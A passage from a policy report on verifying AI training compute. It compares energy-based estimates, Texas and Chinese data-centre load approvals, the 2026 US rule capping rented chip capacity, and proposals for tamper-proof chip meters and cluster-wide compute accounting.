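Average power measured in earlier runs is a much better guide. Across the models that Patterson and colleagues examined, the standard deviation of power for a given chip was only 2% to 11%. A developer with records of similar runs can therefore project power draw quite well, and most of the remaining uncertainty is in how many hours the chips will run.

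A published energy figure may be a projection rather than a meter reading. The same paper gives 1,287 MWh for GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in 2020. The researchers calculated this by dividing OpenAI's published total of 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP by the measured speed of the chips to get chip-hours, then multiplying by the measured power. If OpenAI had misstated the FLOP, the energy figure would be wrong by the same proportion, so an overseer could not use it to check the compute.

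### The Evolved Transformer estimate

The best-known error in this field is an estimate of the emissions from a neural architecture search, in which a program tries thousands of model designs to find a good one. Google researchers used such a search to find a design called the Evolved Transformer. In 2019 Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum estimated that the search had caused emissions equivalent to 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Patterson and colleagues later put the figure at 3.2 tonnes, smaller by a factor of 88. The first estimate implies that the search used roughly 655 MWh of electricity, while the correction gives 7.5 MWh, a difference of about the same factor.

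| Assumption in the 2019 estimate | What Google did | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Every trial used a full-size model | Trials used a smaller model | 2.3 times |
| Each training step processed a batch of 32,768 | Each step processed a batch of 4,096 | 8 times |
| The search ran on P100 chips | It ran on TPU v2 chips | 3.3 times |
| The building had a PUE of 1.58 | The PUE was 1.10 | 1.4 times |

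Only the first two assumptions were mistakes about the search itself, and together they account for a factor of 18.7. The rest of the gap reflects a different scenario, because Strubell and her co-authors deliberately modelled a common chip in an average American data centre. It is therefore somewhat unfair to quote 88 as the size of their error.

They also underestimated power, assuming 189 watts per P100, while Patterson and colleagues measured 296 watts on a similar job. Correcting only that assumption would have raised the estimate by 57% and made it less accurate, because the estimate was already too high. A more accurate power reading does not correct an outsider's misunderstanding of what the chips were doing.

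The details of the smaller trials were public, but the search paper scattered them over several subsections. Everyone who wrote that paper also co-wrote the correction, so they knew the set-up, but they also had an interest in a low figure. The correction's figure of 7.5 MWh combines logged chip-hours, measured power and the building's PUE, and no outside meter confirms it. But the search paper itself reports the smaller models and batches, so the largest part of the correction does not depend on Google's word.

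Popular news reports added a separate mistake by presenting the estimate for the search as an estimate for training one model. Developers run such a search once for a type of problem and can reuse the result. Google, for example, used the Evolved Transformer design in its chatbot Meena without a new search.

### Software estimators and a plug-in meter

Researchers often estimate energy with software. The simplest calculators multiply running time by a chip's rated power. Others, such as the free package CodeCarbon, read the chips' built-in power sensors every few seconds and add up the results.

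Even these readings can contain assumptions. *Calculating Software's Energy Use and Carbon Emissions* (2025), a survey of such tools, classes CodeCarbon as both a monitor and an estimator, because it reads power from NVIDIA's chips but uses rated or fixed values for the main processor and memory. *The Environmental Cost of LLMs in AIED* (2026), a paper on AI in education, reports that when CodeCarbon can't get a reading, it assumes the hardware is using half its rated power. An overseer who receives a CodeCarbon total would need to know how much of it the software measured.

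Fischer (2025), in *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, tested both approaches against an ordinary energy meter plugged in between a workstation and the wall socket. A camera photographed the meter at the start and end of each experiment, and software read the numbers from the photos. The workstation had one NVIDIA RTX 4090 graphics chip and an Intel processor. Fischer ran 30 image classifiers for two minutes each and 20 language models for 15 minutes each, and averaged three runs.

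Both methods were off by up to 40%. The simple calculation assumed a constant 300 watts, which was too high for small models and too low for large ones. The highest draw at the socket was 534 watts. CodeCarbon's estimates rose with the power drawn by larger models but were always too low, because it could not measure power supply losses or the consumption of other components. For both methods, the absolute error tended to grow with model size.

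These experiments used finished models on a single machine, so the percentages may not apply to training on thousands of chips. A cluster has more network equipment and cooling that chip sensors don't measure, but its operator can also meter whole racks. CodeCarbon should still underestimate a cluster's electricity use, because software that reads only the chips leaves out the rest of the equipment.

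A consistent error is easier to correct than a random one. *The Environmental Cost of LLMs in AIED* cites earlier tests in which CodeCarbon usually underestimated energy use by about 20%. If that held for every run, an overseer could remove most of the error by multiplying each estimate by 1.25. If the underestimate instead varied from run to run and could reach 40%, actual use might be as much as 1.67 times the estimate, and the overseer could be sure a run was within an energy cap only if its estimate was below 60% of the cap.

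Online calculators did worse on larger models. In April 2021, Patterson and colleagues compared emissions estimates from two calculators with their own figures. One calculator's estimates ranged from 0.53 to 1.64 times those figures, and the other's from 0.91 to 2.42 times. Part of that spread comes from assumptions about how the local grid generates electricity, which would not affect a limit set in kilowatt-hours.

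### Requested and metered load in Texas

Before a large data centre connects to the grid, its developer requests a maximum load in megawatts (MW). The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which operates most of the state's grid, found that data centres with opening dates from 2022 to 2024 peaked, on average, at 49.8% of the load requested (*Long-Term Hourly Peak Demand and Energy Forecast*, 2025). Projects also ran late by an average of about 220 days, according to ERCOT's *Long Term Load Forecast Update 2025 2031 and Methodology Changes* (2025), although the forecast assumes a delay of 180 days.

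Some projects have no signed contract, only a letter from an officer of the local grid company vouching for them. Of those due to open in 2024, 55.4% had connected by February 2025. ERCOT multiplies the two percentages, so in the worked example in its *2025 RTP Load Update* (2025), a 100 MW data centre with only a letter counts as 27.6 MW.

Rosenberg, Goldberg and colleagues, in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, used meter readings from 54 Texas data centres to forecast demand for ERCOT. At sites with at least four and a half years of readings, the highest load levelled off at 40% to 50% of the authorised connection after two years. The average daily figure stayed around 20% for the first 1,000 days and then rose gradually to 30%. A 100 MW connection could deliver 876,000 MWh in a year, but at these rates the site would use at most about 175,000 to 263,000 MWh.

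Training clusters probably run much closer to their limits. Only six of the 54 sites were large AI data centres, compared with 28 for general cloud services and 13 for cryptocurrency. Any site with four and a half years of readings by August 2025 had also opened by early 2021, before the current AI boom.

A connection request also isn't quite a projection of energy use, because a developer may reserve room for later expansion or apply in several places for a project it will build only once. If requests counted against an energy limit, developers would have a reason to ask for less, and the 49.8% figure would no longer be reliable.

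The gap between estimated and metered electricity matters more as requests multiply. Data-centre requests for 2030 rose from 29,614 MW in ERCOT's 2024 forecast to 77,965 MW a year later. By 21 May 2026, ERCOT (2026) was tracking about 438,000 MW of large loads seeking connection, around 89% of it for data centres. A preliminary forecast that spring put peak demand in 2032 at 367,790 MW, more than four times the record of 85,508 MW. Click2Houston's *Texas grid operator forecasts massive growth in demand* (2026) reports that state officials agreed the forecast was probably too high.

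State lawmakers had directed ERCOT to include the utilities' figures, and Utility Dive reports that ERCOT had concerns about using the result for planning. Texas Scorecard quotes a new rule that allows ERCOT to seek adjustments based on "actual historical realization rates". An overseer of AI training could similarly compare each developer's past projections with metered totals and use the difference to correct the next projection. It would have to start collecting both figures several training runs before it needed them.

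### Approval on projected consumption in China

China goes further than Texas and uses projected consumption to decide whether a project may go ahead. Under the National Development and Reform Commission's 2023 rules on energy conservation review, *固定资产投资项目节能审查办法*, a company could not start building a project subject to review until the project had passed, and could not operate one built without passing. A newer version, Decree No. 31, adds an assessment of carbon emissions, according to the UN Environment Programme's summary, *Decree of the National Development and Reform Commission*.

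The projected total also determines which authority reviews a project. Under a draft for Zhejiang province, *浙江省固定资产投资项目节能审查和碳排放评价实施办法（征求意见稿）*, counties generally review projects expected to use between 1,000 and 5,000 tonnes of coal equivalent a year, and cities review those between 5,000 and 10,000. The province is responsible for larger projects but delegates those below 50,000 tonnes to cities. Projects in key sectors that reach 500,000 tonnes go to the national commission. A tonne of coal equivalent is about 8.14 MWh, so the province's threshold of 10,000 tonnes corresponds to a constant load of 9.3 MW. If the hypothetical cluster of 16,000 chips drew 20 MW including cooling, it would use 175,200 MWh a year, or about 21,500 tonnes.

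Authorities check projects after approval but rely on the owner for much of the checking. The Shaanxi Development and Reform Commission's *陕西省固定资产投资项目节能验收实施办法（试行）（征求意见稿）*, a draft on acceptance checks, requires the owner to compare the finished project with the approved plan, including its equipment, energy meters and total consumption. The owner writes the report or hires someone to write it, and must not operate the project if it fails.

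This check takes place before the project starts operating or, if there is a trial period, normally within six months of the trial's start. In Texas, however, load kept rising for the first one to two years. A data centre that fills up at a similar pace could pass the check in Shaanxi while half-empty and later exceed its approved consumption.

Later inspections partly fill this gap. The Beijing Municipal Commission of Development and Reform's *北京市发展和改革委员会2025年第四季度固定资产投资项目节能审查双随机执法检查结果* lists random inspections from late 2025, including online checks of two data-centre projects on 2 December. Inspectors found no violations at either project, but the published results do not include consumption figures.

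Shanghai has the strongest basis for metering. Under the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市用能单位能源管理中心验收办法*, a data centre qualifies for a subsidy only if its energy-management system records consumption in real time and connects to the city's online monitoring platform. In 2026 the commission also required large computing facilities to report on their compliance with energy standards. Those standards limit energy per unit of output, so an efficient data centre could comply regardless of its total electricity use.

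Chinese planners have also dealt with unused capacity. The government's *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*, a plan for greener data centres, discourages new large projects in cities where data centres that have been open for more than a year have filled less than half their rack space.

No Chinese authority appears to have published approved and metered totals side by side for data centres. Shanghai has projections on file and meters online, so it could presumably produce such a comparison. This would show projection error better than the Texas figures do, because the Chinese projections are for annual consumption rather than the largest load a site might ever need.

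US federal agencies have difficulty obtaining even metered electricity figures for data centres. Offutt and Zhu (2026), writing for the Congressional Research Service, describe a Senate bill that would authorise two agencies to collect data on the centres' annual consumption.

### An energy limit in place of a compute limit

To use an energy limit as a compute limit, an overseer has to know how many FLOP a chip performs per kilowatt-hour. A kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million watt-seconds, so the figure is the chip's speed divided by its power, multiplied by 3.6 million. The P100 ran at 6.7 trillion FLOP/s and 296 watts when training a translation model:

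6.7 × 10^12 ÷ 296 × 3.6 × 10^6 ≈ 8.1 × 10^16 FLOP per kWh

The next generation, the V100, ran at 24.6 trillion FLOP/s and 330 watts when training GPT-3. That is 2.7 × 10^17 FLOP per kilowatt-hour, 3.3 times as much as the previous generation, though part of the gain may come from training a different model. The rated figures suggest a 6.6-fold gain, because both chips are rated at 300 watts and the V100's peak speed is 6.6 times as high.

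The table applies the same calculation to four chips, using measurements by Patterson and colleagues. The last column shows how much training each chip could do at a PUE of 1.10 under a hypothetical cap of 1,287 MWh, the estimated energy used to train GPT-3.

| Chip and model trained | FLOP per kWh | Compute within the cap (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| P100, translation model | 8.1 × 10^16 | 9.5 × 10^22 |
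| V100, GPT-3 | 2.7 × 10^17 | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| TPU v2, translation model | 4.5 × 10^17 | 5.3 × 10^23 |
| TPU v3, T5 | 5.3 × 10^17 | 6.2 × 10^23 |

The TPU v2 did 5.6 times as much work per kilowatt-hour as the P100, a chip from the same period, on the same model. Google's next generation was about 1.4 times as efficient as the TPU v2. An energy cap would therefore have favoured whoever had the best chips, and an overseer would have had to lower it with each generation to keep the compute limit constant. Moving the same chips from a building with a PUE of 1.59 to one with a PUE of 1.11 also allows 43% more compute for the same electricity.

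These chips are several generations old, and the ratios between current ones will differ, but the difficulty will remain as long as manufacturers improve efficiency. Developers can also get more operations from a kilowatt-hour without buying new chips by switching to shorter number formats.

One clear advantage of an energy limit is that the utility usually owns the site meter. The customer checks the reading to avoid overpaying and the utility checks it to avoid losing revenue, so neither can easily falsify it without the other noticing. The exception is a site with a power plant, where an overseer would also have to meter the generator. ERCOT has a separate category for large loads located behind an existing generator.

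Even a correct meter reading gives only the site's total electricity use, and the site may use most of it to answer customers' questions. Patterson and colleagues cite 2019 estimates by NVIDIA and Amazon that running finished models accounted for 80% to 90% of machine-learning work. A hypothetical training run of 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP that drew a constant 20 MW for 60 days would use 28,800 MWh. If the load stayed at 20 MW, the annual reading would be 175,200 MWh whether the developer served customers for the rest of the year or completed five more such runs, which would bring its training total to about 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

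Readings every few minutes would reveal more, because different jobs draw power in different patterns. Sun and Du (2026), in *数据治理视角下的数据中心算力-电力耦合分析研究*, built a model that relates types of computing task to changes in a data centre's load. It predicts electricity use from information about the computing, but an overseer would need to infer the computing from the electricity use. Several kinds of work can produce the same load, particularly if an operator mixes them to hide a training run. Power sensors closer to the chips may help to check declared workloads, but they would be less simple than a utility's meter.

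The site meter is more useful for ruling out large runs. Under the assumptions for the invented cluster, a run of 10^25 FLOP uses about 8,700 MWh. With chips three times as efficient, it would still use 2,900 MWh, which is a constant load of 0.33 MW over a year. An overseer could request job logs only from sites that used at least that much, unless the developer might be spreading one run across several sites.

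## The US limit on rented chips, which counts capacity

An overseer can enforce a capacity ceiling without finding out how much compute or electricity a developer used. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department introduced such a ceiling for data centres abroad that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

In October 2023 BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, barred exports of advanced AI chips to countries other than China if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that Chinese companies could no longer buy the chips but could apparently still rent time on them abroad, and that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates that rented clusters provide a third of the compute China can use to train its most advanced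 models, or the equivalent of about 1.2 million NVIDIA H100 chips.

### Who needs a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that gives restricted companies access to a "significant volume" of computing power. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The bureau decides applications case by case.

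A significant volume means more than 12 million units of aggregate Total Processing Performance (TPP), according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The ceiling applies to a single data centre or to a group of "linked data centers", which share resources and balance workloads as one. If two linked sites rent 7 million and 8 million TPP to restricted companies, each is below the ceiling but together they exceed it.

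It is less clear whether a data centre has to add together the capacity it rents to different customers. The rule's introduction refers in one place to "companies" and in another to "an entity", and the law firms' summaries vary in the same way. If the ceiling applies to all restricted customers together, ten small, unrelated Chinese firms could push a data centre over it.

Suppliers must ask data centres who owns their customers. If a data centre cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about the restricted use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The rule also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a Chinese company. An operator of chips already installed needs authorisation if it later starts renting out more than the ceiling allows, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced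 Computing* (2026).

Data centres that were already above the ceiling have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Shipments on their way when the rule took effect had 30 days to arrive. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January, so the details may change. Holland & Knight's account of 1 December gives the same ceiling and effective date as the earlier summaries.

The main exemption is for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content. The computing power must serve no other purpose, and using the exemption requires filing a report with BIS. Data centres inside the United States are also outside the rule for now, though ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this.

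A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send any number of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Recipients with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments.

Staying below 12 million TPP does not always remove the need for a licence. BIS now says that the 2023 wording already covered chips for a data centre where a restricted company has remote use of more than half of the total compute. On that reading, a small site that rents all its chips to one Chinese company has needed a licence since 2023. This may be hard to defend in court because, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out, BIS had previously advised that providing computing power as a service was not subject to the export regulations.

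### Converting TPP into chips and FLOP

A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. If the chip supports several number formats, the highest result counts. The H100's 16-bit peak gives

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

and its 8-bit peak gives almost exactly the same result, because the speed doubles when the length halves. TPP therefore avoids the choice between peak speeds that made hardware estimates for DeepSeek-V3 differ by a factor of two. Under the export regulations, which CustomsMobile reproduces, licence applicants add up the TPP of every chip to get the aggregate.

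The ceiling is therefore about 760 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,800), which is also ChinaTalk's figure. The same ceiling would allow about 2,400 of the older A100s, which are less than a third as fast.

To convert the ceiling into a combined peak speed, divide it by the number of bits. In 16-bit arithmetic that gives 750,000 trillion FLOP/s, or 7.5 × 10^17. If the chips run at 40% utilisation for a year of 31.5 million seconds, they perform

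7.5 × 10^17 × 0.40 × 31.5 × 10^6 ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP

This is just below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but the total depends on how long the chips run and how well the developer uses them.

| Time at the ceiling | 20% utilisation | 40% utilisation | 60% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 1.2 × 10^24 | 2.3 × 10^24 | 3.5 × 10^24 |
| 1 year | 4.7 × 10^24 | 9.5 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^25 |
| 2 years | 9.5 × 10^24 | 1.9 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^25 |
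| 3 years | 1.4 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^25 | 4.3 × 10^25 |

All these totals assume 16-bit arithmetic and would double in 8-bit at the same utilisation.

### A limit on speed but not on the total

Because a capacity ceiling does not limit training time, it mainly delays fairly small runs. DeepSeek-V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours would have taken about 153 days on 760 chips, compared with 57 days on the 2,048 that DeepSeek used. A ceiling of 12 million TPP would have delayed that model by about three months.

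The ceiling would be a much greater obstacle to a larger run. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take more than ten years, by which time competitors with more chips would have made the model obsolete. In practice, then, the ceiling limits total training compute to what a developer can use before the model is too old to be useful. Nobody can state that total in advance, because it depends on how long the developer is willing to wait and how quickly the field moves.

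In ChinaTalk's model, each additional 10 percentage points of China's rented compute that the rule blocks would delay the growth of China's frontier compute by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028. The model counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips. ChinaTalk expects the gap in the capabilities of Chinese AI models to be smaller than the gap in compute.

A ceiling without a time element can also restrict a short rental while allowing a long one that performs far more computation. Suppose a Chinese company rents 800 H100s for one week and uses them at 40% utilisation. It performs 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, and the supplier needs a licence. Another company rents 750 H100s for three years, at the same utilisation, in a large data centre where most customers are not Chinese. It stays below the ceiling but performs 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost 150 times as much.

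An earlier American rule would have limited how much capacity a buyer could add each year. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 included an exception for small orders that allowed each recipient up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year (Mondaq, *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*, 2025), or about 1,700 H100s. A buyer who installed the full amount at the start of each year would have had 5,100 chips in the third year, and could have performed about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in total by the end of that year at 40% utilisation. BIS never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

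### What a cloud provider's records can add

A cloud provider knows how many chips each customer rented and for how long, because it bills for them. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose that governments use such records to check what AI developers report. They argue that billing information and basic technical data about the hardware would probably be enough to estimate a customer's compute and to distinguish large-scale training from running a finished model. The provider would not have to read the customer's code or data.

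The provider can put these records into the hardware formula, but it has to choose a peak speed. The table gives the usage corresponding to 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation.

| Peak speed assumed | Chip-hours for 10^26 FLOP | Time on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| A100, 16-bit (312 trillion FLOP/s) | 223 million | 927 days |
| H100, 16-bit (989 trillion FLOP/s) | 70 million | 293 days |
| H100, 8-bit (1,979 trillion FLOP/s) | 35 million | 146 days |

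A provider that assumes 16-bit arithmetic would therefore report 5 × 10^25 FLOP for a customer who had trained in 8-bit and reached 10^26. Assuming a utilisation rate instead of measuring it adds another error. If the provider assumes 40% and the true rate is anywhere from 20% to 60%, actual compute could be between 0.5 and 1.5 times the recorded total.

Even so, an overseer could easily use these records to tell the one-week rental from the three-year one. But Heim and colleagues acknowledge that without access to the customer's code and data, a provider cannot currently verify finer details, such as the type of training data or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. The overseer also has to trust the provider, unless the chips contain counters that the provider cannot alter.

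One provider's records may cover only part of a model's compute. Suppose a developer splits 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP equally among three providers. Each provider correctly records 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and none can tell from its own records that the developer has crossed 10^26. Dividing a single pre-training run among providers is difficult because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but a developer could easily pre-train with one provider, generate synthetic data with another and do reinforcement learning with a third. An authority would have to collect all three records and recognise the developer in each, even if the developer had rented through subsidiaries.

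Heim and colleagues would also apply the rules to AI companies that own their data centres, so that a developer could not avoid them by calling its use internal. At these companies the provider and the developer are the same, so the provider's records are not an independent check.

Customers could also avoid the US limit by using several providers, because it applies to each data centre or linked group, not to everything one customer rents. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers, for a total of 7,000, without exceeding the limit at any of them. At 40% utilisation, these chips could perform 8.7 × 10^25 FLOP in a year. If the company connected the sites to train a single model, BIS could argue that they had become linked data centres, but that argument would not work if the company used each site for a separate job.

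### The case for and against counting capacity

Counting capacity lets both sides calculate the figure before the customer uses any chips. The provider multiplies the number of chips in the contract by their TPP, and doesn't have to forecast utilisation, exclude failed experiments or decide whether recomputation counts. An inspector can check the number of chips installed. Unlike an energy cap, a ceiling in TPP needs no adjustment for better chips, because it allows fewer of them as they get faster.

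Chips are harder to count when customers share them. If a provider lets a customer draw on any of 10,000 H100s as needed, but the customer never uses more than 500 at once, it is unclear whether the customer has "access" to 500 or 10,000. Counting 500 seems more sensible, but the provider would then need usage records to show that the customer stayed below the ceiling.

Identifying who is using the chips is also much harder than counting them, and a customer using a false name can evade a capacity ceiling as easily as a limit based on usage records. ChinaTalk reports that rented capacity already reaches Chinese companies through seemingly innocuous intermediaries.

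The strongest objection to a capacity ceiling as a way of limiting training is that it also applies to users who train nothing. ChinaTalk notes that this ceiling is low enough to cover large deployments of finished models. A company that rents 800 H100s to answer customers' questions counts the same as one that rents them to train a new model, and idle chips count too. BIS partly intends this, because it wants to restrict both the training and the running of advanced models. But a government that wanted to limit only training would, with such a ceiling, also restrict a great deal of computing it had no objection to.

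BIS made an exception for one such use, recommender systems, so the rule depends on what the chips do. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) notes that the exemption excludes systems that incorporate generative models. A data centre operator can count a customer's chips but may not be able to tell whether they are ranking videos or training a model that generates them. This potential loophole is large. The operator of the two biggest sites in Johor, the Malaysian state with most of the tracked rented capacity, gets 69% of its revenue from a company with a short-video platform. ChinaTalk believes the company is probably ByteDance.

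Other harmless users need a licence. BIS expects about 100 more applications a year, which seems manageable. But according to ChinaTalk, it has not stated what factors it will consider. A Chinese carmaker that wants 1,000 H100s for crash simulations can quickly work out that its supplier needs a licence, but cannot predict whether BIS will grant it. BIS could make approval easier by requiring the data centre to report chip-hours and types of workload as a condition of the licence. Customers below the ceiling would then need no monitoring, and those above it could show that they were not training large models.

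## Meters in chips and data centres

A rival government would have little reason to accept a data centre's own report of its chip-hours. An overseer who does not trust the operator needs a reading that the operator cannot alter. That reading could come from a counter inside each chip, a second processor that records the operations behind every result, or sensors outside the chips.

### Counters inside the chip

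AI chips already contain performance counters, which engineers use to find out why a program runs slowly. These counters track floating-point operations, among other things, but the user can reset them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes secure meters that would count the same operations without letting the user change the total.

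A circuit would count the operations as the chip performs them. The chip would copy the total to permanent memory so that it isn't lost when the chip is switched off. That memory is slow and wears out if the chip writes to it constantly, so O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the total about once an hour, with a capacitor holding enough energy to save the latest value if the power fails. The chip would sign the total with a secret key that never leaves it. The overseer, who would already have the matching public key, could check that the total came from that chip and that nobody had changed it on the way.

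The overseer would then add up the totals from all the chips. In the invented cluster of 16,000 chips at 40% utilisation, each counter would rise by about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP an hour and the cluster's total by 2.3 × 10^22. The total is accurate only if the overseer's list includes every chip. If the operator left 2,000 off, the overseer would miss an eighth of the compute even though every reading was correct. O'Gara and colleagues therefore also want chips to be able to prove which other chips they exchange data with.

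A secure meter could both report use and enforce a limit. Under one proposal, a chip would need a licence that expires after a set amount of computation, and its owner would have to get a new licence from the regulator to keep using the chip.

Metering depends on the operator being unable to forge a reading, even though the operator has the chips in its own building for years. Baker and colleagues doubt that today's chips are secure enough. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies for protecting data and verifying software. Makers can fix some flaws with new firmware, the low-level software that runs a device, but they usually can't repair flaws in the circuits. Much of the research on tampering concerns small devices such as smart cards,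 whereas an AI chip draws hundreds of watts, so any protective enclosure has to let a lot of heat out.

### Records attached to each result

Even an unforgeable counter does not show which model the operations were used for. Suppose a cluster's counters rise by 6 × 10^25 FLOP in 110 days, and the law caps each model at 5 × 10^25. The counters would give the same total whether the developer trained two lawful models with 3 × 10^25 FLOP each or one unlawful model with 6 × 10^25.

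*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design that could tell these cases apart. Each AI chip, or a small group of chips, would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a separate "guarantee processor" that can inspect the data and instructions going in and out. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could also disable the chip permanently.

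Whenever the chip produced an intermediate result, such as a set of corrections to a model's parameters, the guarantee processor would attach a signed record of the operations used to produce it. If three chips contributed 2, 3 and 1 × 10^18 FLOP to a combined set of corrections, the record for that set would show 6 × 10^18 FLOP. The next processor to use that result would add its own operations. The system could calculate the total for the finished model by following the records back to the random values with which training began.

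Each chip calculates its corrections from parameters that earlier training produced, so adding up the chips' records can count that training more than once. Suppose 10^24 FLOP have gone into the parameters so far and 1,000 chips each use a copy of them. If every chip's record included those operations, adding the records would count the same 10^24 FLOP 1,000 times, for a total of 10^27 FLOP. The records therefore have to keep new operations separate from earlier ones.

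Petrie and colleagues also acknowledge that if another model generated some of the training data, the recorded total could omit the compute used to generate it. They expect this problem to be solvable. Until it is solved, the recorded total could be far lower than the total under the EU's guidelines, which include compute used to generate private synthetic data.

If all the records are in place, the guarantee processor could also block any operation that would take a model over a cap. The run would then stop at the cap without an inspector having to notice a breach and order a halt.

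A developer could also use the records to show that a prohibited run did not take place. It would add up the recorded work and idle time of all its chips and show that the total accounts for the data centre's full capacity. This requires a guarantee processor for every chip, or at least every group of chips.

### Accounting for a whole cluster

Compute accounting, as Baker and colleagues describe it, makes a similar comparison with sensors outside the chips. The overseer first estimates how much the cluster was used in total. The operator declares what it ran and hands over the code, data and intermediate results. The overseer repeats randomly chosen parts of that work on separate computers, which both sides have secured, and checks whether the results match. It then subtracts:

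unexplained use = estimated total use − verified declared use

If the remainder is too small for a prohibited run, the operator cannot have carried one out on those chips.

Suppose electricity meters on the servers show that all 16,000 chips in the hypothetical cluster were active for a whole year, or 140 million chip-hours. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, the chips would have performed about 2.0 × 10^26 FLOP. The overseer wants to rule out a run above 5 × 10^25 FLOP, a quarter of that total.

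| Unexplained share | Chip-hours | FLOP at 40%, 16-bit | FLOP at 60%, 16-bit | FLOP at 60%, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7 million | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 3.0 × 10^25 |
| 20% | 28 million | 4.0 × 10^25 | 6.0 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 |

When 5% of the hours are unexplained, the overseer can rule out a prohibited run even if the hidden work ran at 60% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic. When 20% are unexplained, the hidden work is under the cap only if it ran about as efficiently as the rest. An overseer should therefore work out the most compute the unexplained hours could plausibly have produced, instead of applying the cluster's average efficiency.

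A 5% share is not safe indefinitely, because over two years, or across two clusters of this size, the operator could perform up to 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP in the unexplained hours. The tolerable share shrinks as the operator acquires more chips, unless the cap rises too. Baker and colleagues accept that sensors outside the chips are imprecise and recommend them mainly where a small undeclared fraction would do little harm.

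### How an honest operator can look suspicious

To find the unexplained share, the overseer has to convert the declared work into chip-hours. One of the methods that Baker and colleagues set out is to divide the verified operations by the amount a chip performs in an hour:

chip-hours accounted for = declared model FLOP / (peak FLOP per hour × assumed utilisation)

Suppose the overseer verifies 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP of declared work in the invented cluster. If it assumes 40% utilisation, the work accounts for 133 million chip-hours and leaves about 5% of the cluster's chip-hours unexplained. If it assumes 47.5%, the same work accounts for only 112 million and leaves about 20% unexplained. The operator's behaviour is the same in both cases, but under the second assumption the overseer can no longer rule out a prohibited run.

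If the overseer assumes that an operator's software is less efficient than it is, the operator could finish the declared work early and have chips free for something else. Baker and colleagues therefore want a high assumption, based on what developers achieve in practice with similar work and hardware. An honest operator with slower software would then be unable to account for all its chip-hours. They suggest helping such an operator improve its software, possibly with compensation, though they recognise that this would mean giving technology to a rival.

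This seems to me a serious weakness for training, because utilisation varies widely and a difference of 7.5 percentage points changed the result in the example. The overseer would have to test the operator's actual code on the same kind of chip to get a reliable figure.

Another method is to estimate the number of operations from the power the chips draw. The energy per operation varies with the number format, the type of work and the chip's settings, so two very different amounts of computation can use the same amount of electricity. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured the effect of this variation on NVIDIA A100 chips. It calculated the largest amount of hidden computation that a perfect power meter could fail to rule out, as a share of what the machine could do at full speed in the declared number format.

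The share of work that an operator could hide was 116% in the worst case. It can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster format than the declared work. The 116% figure is an upper bound that real hardware may not reach, but an operator who deliberately matched the expected energy use could still hide at least 41%. The share fell to 5.9% under the tightest restrictions on the operator, which included letting the overseer repeat the declared work under the same operating conditions.

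At full speed, the invented cluster could perform 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. If the A100 results applied to its chips, 41% of that total would be 2.0 × 10^26 FLOP, as much as the whole cluster performs in a year at 40% utilisation. Even 5.9% would be 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP. Only the tightest restrictions would rule out a run above 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The calculation also assumes that the operator did the work it declared, which a power meter alone cannot establish.

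### Recognising training from its power use

The overseer could also look for signs of training in the hours that remain unexplained. When thousands of chips train a model together, they alternate between calculating, which takes a lot of power, and exchanging results, which takes less. The cycle lasts about a second. Chips that answer users' questions don't have such a regular cycle.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a program that follows this rhythm in the power supply to a whole data centre. From five minutes of readings, the program detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator made no attempt to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It needed only two meter readings a second.

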